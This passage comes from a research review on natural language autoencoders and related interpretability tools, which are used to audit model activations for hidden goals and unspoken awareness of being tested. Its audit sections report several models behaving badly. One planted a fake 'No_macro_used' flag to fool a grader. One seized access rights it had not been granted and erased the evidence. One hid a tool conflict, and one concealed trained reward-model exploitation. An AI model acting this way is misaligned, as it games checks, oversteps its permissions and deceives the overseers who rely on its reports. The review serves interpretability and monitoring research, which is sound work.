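Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims than the standard method and conveys about as much. On a test of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly better for Gemma and somewhat worse for the other two models. Late in training, its share of unsupported claims was near or below the level after the warm start, whereas the standard method's share had risen by up to 11 percentage points.

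The theory doesn't explain this improvement. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't change if true sentences are consistently replaced with false ones, and the team acknowledges that it may still reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor, which could have helped by itself. Even with the improvement, most claims remain unsupported.

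### Training the target so that claims can be checked

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* first tried to fix the decoder by rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on. The decoder learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but the independent audit found no increase in grounded claims. Pulling the target model's activations towards their reconstructions was worse, because it erased any information in the activations that the text had left out.

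The paper's own method, RECAP, trains the target model instead. A developer chooses some content in advance and adds simple linear classifiers, called heads, that have to predict it from the activation. The target then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}\big(h(\theta), y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $y$ is the chosen content, and $w$ sets the weight given to the heads. The heads work directly on the activation, without any text in which a code could form. To make sure that the target and the heads haven't just adapted to each other, the paper measures success with new probes trained afterwards.

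In the story models, new probes recovered the chosen facts every time. New NLAs for these targets stated almost all of those facts correctly, and no codes appeared. The target's prediction loss rose by a negligible 0.001 nats per token.

The loss rose more for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen content was whether each of a set of words occurred in the last 64 tokens. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the target gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Given the uncertainty, the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, or 13–18% less probability, which few developers would accept.

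The probes benefited more fully from RECAP than the decoder did. A new decoder's claims about the words were true 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time, and larger or differently trained decoders were still less accurate. The probe is therefore more reliable, and its main use is to check the decoder's claims. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

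That check also withstood an attack that defeated the reconstruction score. The attacker replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word kept the score highest. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the ordinary probe fell to 51%, about chance.

The protection covers only the chosen content. The RECAP probe had no advantage on words outside the list. The protection also fades when training continues without the heads, and most of the gain was gone within 250 steps. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of the gain. A developer would therefore have to plan for RECAP from the start and maintain it through every later round of training.

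The paper's result is also limited by the kind of content it tested. A user can check whether a word occurs in the last 64 tokens by reading them. To verify a claim about a hidden goal in the same way, a developer would need training examples with the correct answer about the goal, and nobody has those answers.

### Scoring candidate phrases

Another option is to treat free text only as a source of suggestions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduced Concept Lens, which collects candidate phrases and then compares each one with the activation.

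One of its test sentences requires the model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model should represent the concept of a black hole before it produces that answer.

1. A relative of the logit lens called J-lens, which allows for how later layers usually transform an activation, ranks single tokens. "Black" comes eighth.
2. The target model receives the original sentence and completes promising tokens into phrases, such as "black hole".
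3. Each phrase goes into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations at that unrelated statement, minus what is usual there, give a vector for the phrase.
4. Concept Lens ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation.

Step 4 does not score a fluent phrase higher for being likely. The phrase also cannot acquire a private meaning shared only by a decoder and a reconstructor, because the unmodified target model produces its vector and no decoder is trained together with a reconstructor.

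Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences with a hidden intermediate concept, using five models. The right phrase was among the top ten 36.6% of the time with J-lens and 54.5% with R-lens, a variant that works better on early layers. With a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, the figure was 21.7%, mainly because the list contained only about a quarter of the right phrases. These figures overstate the success a user could expect, because a hit at any tested layer counted and a user wouldn't know which layer to trust.

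Most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was missing from the suggested candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases. An NLA could in principle suggest better candidates, though the team didn't test this. The method also takes little compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters and an existing lens, setup takes about six minutes on one A100 processor, and a query across all 52 layers takes about four seconds.

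Ranking phrases loses much of the appeal of free text, because a ranking can identify "black hole" as a topic but can't express that the model is using it to reach "event horizon". Some phrase will always rank first, even if none of the candidates is right. Gong and colleagues add that their sentences only imply an intermediate concept, so when "black hole" ranks low, the method may have missed it or the model may have reached the answer without it.

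## Whether the text describes what drives the output

An explanation can describe an activation correctly and still give the wrong reason for the target model's answer. In the invented Vienna example, the activation contained Austria, but the model derived the river directly from the city. Years of work with probes have identified many things that activations contain, and Barez and colleagues caution that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from these findings.

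An intervention is a more direct test of a cause. Researchers change one thing, leave everything else alone and measure how the output responds. A change to the prompt tests whether a part of the input mattered, while a change to an activation, from $h$ to $h'$, tests whether the internal state at that position mattered. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the effect is

$$P(y \mid x, h') - P(y \mid x, h)$$

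A decoder receives only $h$, the model's actual hidden state. A claim about what caused the output is also about what the model would have done in a different state, so supporting such a claim with the decoder's text requires a second experiment.

### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns text into an activation, so researchers can design an intervention by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this in four steps:

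1. The decoder writes an explanation $z$ of the activation $h$.
2. The researchers change the part they want to test, which gives an edited explanation $z'$.
3. The reconstructor $R$ turns both versions into activations, and the researchers take the difference, $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
4. They rescale the difference and add it to the original activation while the target model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

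The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, and if the two are at right angles, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees. Adding a difference keeps everything in $h$ that the explanation left out, and it cancels errors that the reconstructor makes in both versions.

The researchers first tried this on a rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were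 odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A simpler intervention, called direct patching, replaces the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited explanation. It had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", but that test used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

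The experiment is good evidence that the state at the line break influences the rhyme. It can't confirm individual sentences in the explanation, because the researchers changed every mention of rabbits at once, including those in invented verses. They also point out that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without replacing one plan with another.

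Their second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contains a reward function that favors even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number. With it, the model almost always gives an even number, such as 42, and never mentions the reward, but the NLA's explanations do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of the final ">" of the reward tag, where the model encoded this information strongly. They averaged the resulting vectors from five explanations, added the average at that one position and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it can't have worked just by promoting a word from the edited text. They take this as evidence that the explanation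 captured a belief about the reward that the model held before it chose a number.

The reward information at that position clearly affected the output, but it is less clear that the model came to treat even numbers as penalized. Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that only weakened the reward information would have had the same effect. Asking for any number, odd or even, could separate these explanations. A penalty on even numbers should then make odd numbers more common than they are without a reward function, whereas a weaker reward should only return their share to that level.

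The behaviour is also fragile. Whether Opus gives an even number depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even the numerical details of how the model runs. The researchers had trouble reproducing the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, and they call the setting a toy.

### Checking explanations with other methods

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while processing the question and had relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

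Each explanation covers a single position, so it can't show which earlier position influenced the answer. To find out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active across the original problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the answer, but "ends in 91" contributed more.

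The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't explain why Opus left out the tool's result, so it doesn't necessarily support the NLA's account of the model's motive. Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the misreported answer and not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

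An early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in other languages, and researchers checked the NLA explanations of this behavior by searching the training data. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never to other foreign languages.

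This persistence made the researchers suspect the training data, where they later found the half-translated examples mentioned earlier. The examples fit their hypothesis well, but showing that they caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without them. Showing that the "Russian speaker" representation produced the Russian reply would require steering the model away from it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone needed an NLA to come up with these hypotheses. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original NLA study. The team described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. The table shows how often the cause reported in the NLA study was the first guess or among the first three. In "answer thrashing", Opus 4.6 kept stating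 a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one, apparently because it had memorized the problem with a wrong solution.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
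| Planned rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both models finished training before the NLA study appeared, although their training data may have included the earlier work on rhymes. The result weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas. But a list of five guesses doesn't show which one is right, and in the language case the explanations gave the researchers a reason to take one of them seriously. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tools need to get better at distinguishing right hypotheses from wrong ones.

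### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Developers test how a model behaves in dangerous situations, and the results are misleading if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 didn't write down. They decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of the test if a language model grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

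No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers varied three things that should affect its belief and checked whether the NLA readings changed accordingly.

The decoded text showed suspicion of a test more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected one. The rate of written suspicion exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's announcement of the method reports decoded rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the grader flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

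The researchers steered the model using a vector computed from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this vector raised the NLA readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. This mainly shows that the decoder responds to the direction they added. A stronger result came from three other evaluations, in which subtracting the vector reduced both the NLA readings and the model's own written remarks.

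Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

Together, these checks make it likely that the readings track something related to recognising a test. The percentages don't measure how often the model believes it is in a test, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers decode. If each explanation has a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware for the same model is 6% with 10 tokens, 26% with 50 and 70% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

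What counts as awareness is also debatable. One explanation that the grader accepted described the text as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can represent a benchmark's format without representing that it is being tested, and the decoder could have added the benchmark's name from its own training. The researchers think such an addition is less likely with an NLA than with a follow-up question to the model, because the decoder receives only one activation and can't combine clues from the whole transcript.

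Even a perfect reading would not show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. An auditor would have to suppress the suspicion and see whether the model behaved worse. These three checks instead measured how the readings changed.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and auditors try to find it, so the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reward-exploiting version of Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. It might add chocolate to a recipe or avoid recommending a visit to the doctor.

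To win, the auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all of the training data.

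In a typical win, the agent got the target to write a recipe with chocolate, decoded the response and found text that identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Some explanations named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training text contained nothing about it. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected it to reward models.

The decoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could have added the connection from its own knowledge of the Oxford study. However, as described earlier, the connection never appeared in the text from NLAs for a later layer, which is some evidence that the activation supplied at least part of the idea.

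There are other reasons for caution. The researchers found that the grading rules from earlier work gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The change may be fair, but it favours NLAs, which produce such evidence in plain English. Agents also didn't find significantly more odd behaviours with NLAs. Without training data, agents with an NLA still missed the root cause at least 85% of the time.

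### Hints and hidden methods

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests that come closer to the questions auditors ask. One group covers knowledge that a model uses but can't report well. Qwen3-8B had to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given NLA explanations of its activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, and Qwen's activations held more of this information than Qwen could report. These tests don't show whether Qwen's next word depended on the author's native language.

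Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA explanations reveal when a misleading hint caused a mistake. They gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen answered the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the hint had caused the mistake. If it gave the same wrong answer, the hint had made no difference. They collected 438 cases of each kind and had a language model judge whether the hint had caused the mistake, using an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square.

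The black-square test in the original NLA study required only a fact about the text. The new test is harder because it concerns what Qwen would have done without the hint. The score stopped improving after the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, and the recipe changes described earlier didn't raise it either.

In a third test, Qwen had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, and the decoder received the activation just before the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of the decoder's five explanations mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. The scores on this test and on dating books both fell later in training, even though reconstruction kept improving.

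The mathematics test is lenient because the judge, given the problem and Qwen's answer, accepted any method that could plausibly have led from one to the other. A decoder that recovered only the type of problem could pass by naming the textbook method, even if Qwen had guessed or memorized the answer. To show that Qwen used the method the decoder named, a researcher would have to change an intermediate value in the activations and check whether the answer changed to match.

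Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different reason for each pattern. The activations may contain little information about what the model would do without a hint, which would explain why nothing improved that score. They may contain information about mathematical methods, but it may contribute too little to reconstruction, so the decoder replaces it with details that increase the reward more. Longer training on the same objective would then make the explanations less useful to an auditor. In other cases the decoder may need more training, since it kept improving at naming secret words and injected concepts.

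### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested causal explanations on thousands of ordinary requests. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a piece of code containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

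Gemma's output gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses. CHIVE traced it to the misleading parameter names "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses.

For each experiment, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to say whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed it by 50 points or more, and "no" if by 15 or less. The predictor always received the transcript. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

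None of these tools improved the predictions, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and decoded tokens for Gemma, the change in AUC compared with the transcript alone ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and no difference was statistically reliable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either.

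The predictor did use the tools' output. That output sometimes helped, for instance by revealing that the target had memorized something, but just as often it was misleading or left out what mattered. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood also writes that explanations can mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

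A single activation may not contain the information needed to predict how the model would respond to a different prompt, because it holds the result of processing one prompt and the response to another depends on the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but the information may also be there and current decoders may fail to extract it. Oracles can have trouble predicting even the model's next output. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle given the activations from just before a reply was barely better than chance at predicting whether the target would answer A or B (AUC 0.55).

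Decoders succeeded in secret-word games and audits, where fine-tuning had planted something that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an unexpected "moon" or "reward model" stands out. In the negative result, the cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions "max" and "min" adds nothing to the transcript unless it also states that these names misled the model.

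The study also has limits. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. That rules out steering with edited explanations, the NLA's best source of causal evidence. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The two target models are also much smaller than the Claude models in Anthropic's case studies.

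Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data to teach models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted these changes about as well as Opus 4.8. But when the researchers trained Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models had apparently learned from the examples and gained nothing from access to their own internals.

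Experimenting is therefore the better way to find a cause when the prompt can be edited. A full CHIVE investigation, with roughly 10–15 edits, costs one to two dollars. Decoders are more useful when no edit isolates the suspected cause, but their answers are also hardest to check in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether an unwritten suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour.

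### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of new models since at least Claude Opus 4.6. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a variable named "No_macro_used" set to "True". NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its written output. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case, in which an early version of the same model devised a way to gain access rights it didn't have and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers also used NLAs on training transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and found apparent reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

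In the first two cases, it is on record that the model used the macro and removed the evidence. The motive comes from the explanations, and the right remedy depends on the motive. Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic mostly hedges such findings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In its announcement, Anthropic also recommends confirming findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

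In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities towards monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, had increased demand for such investigations. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because monitors that read only a model's text may miss more problems as models do more of their reasoning internally.
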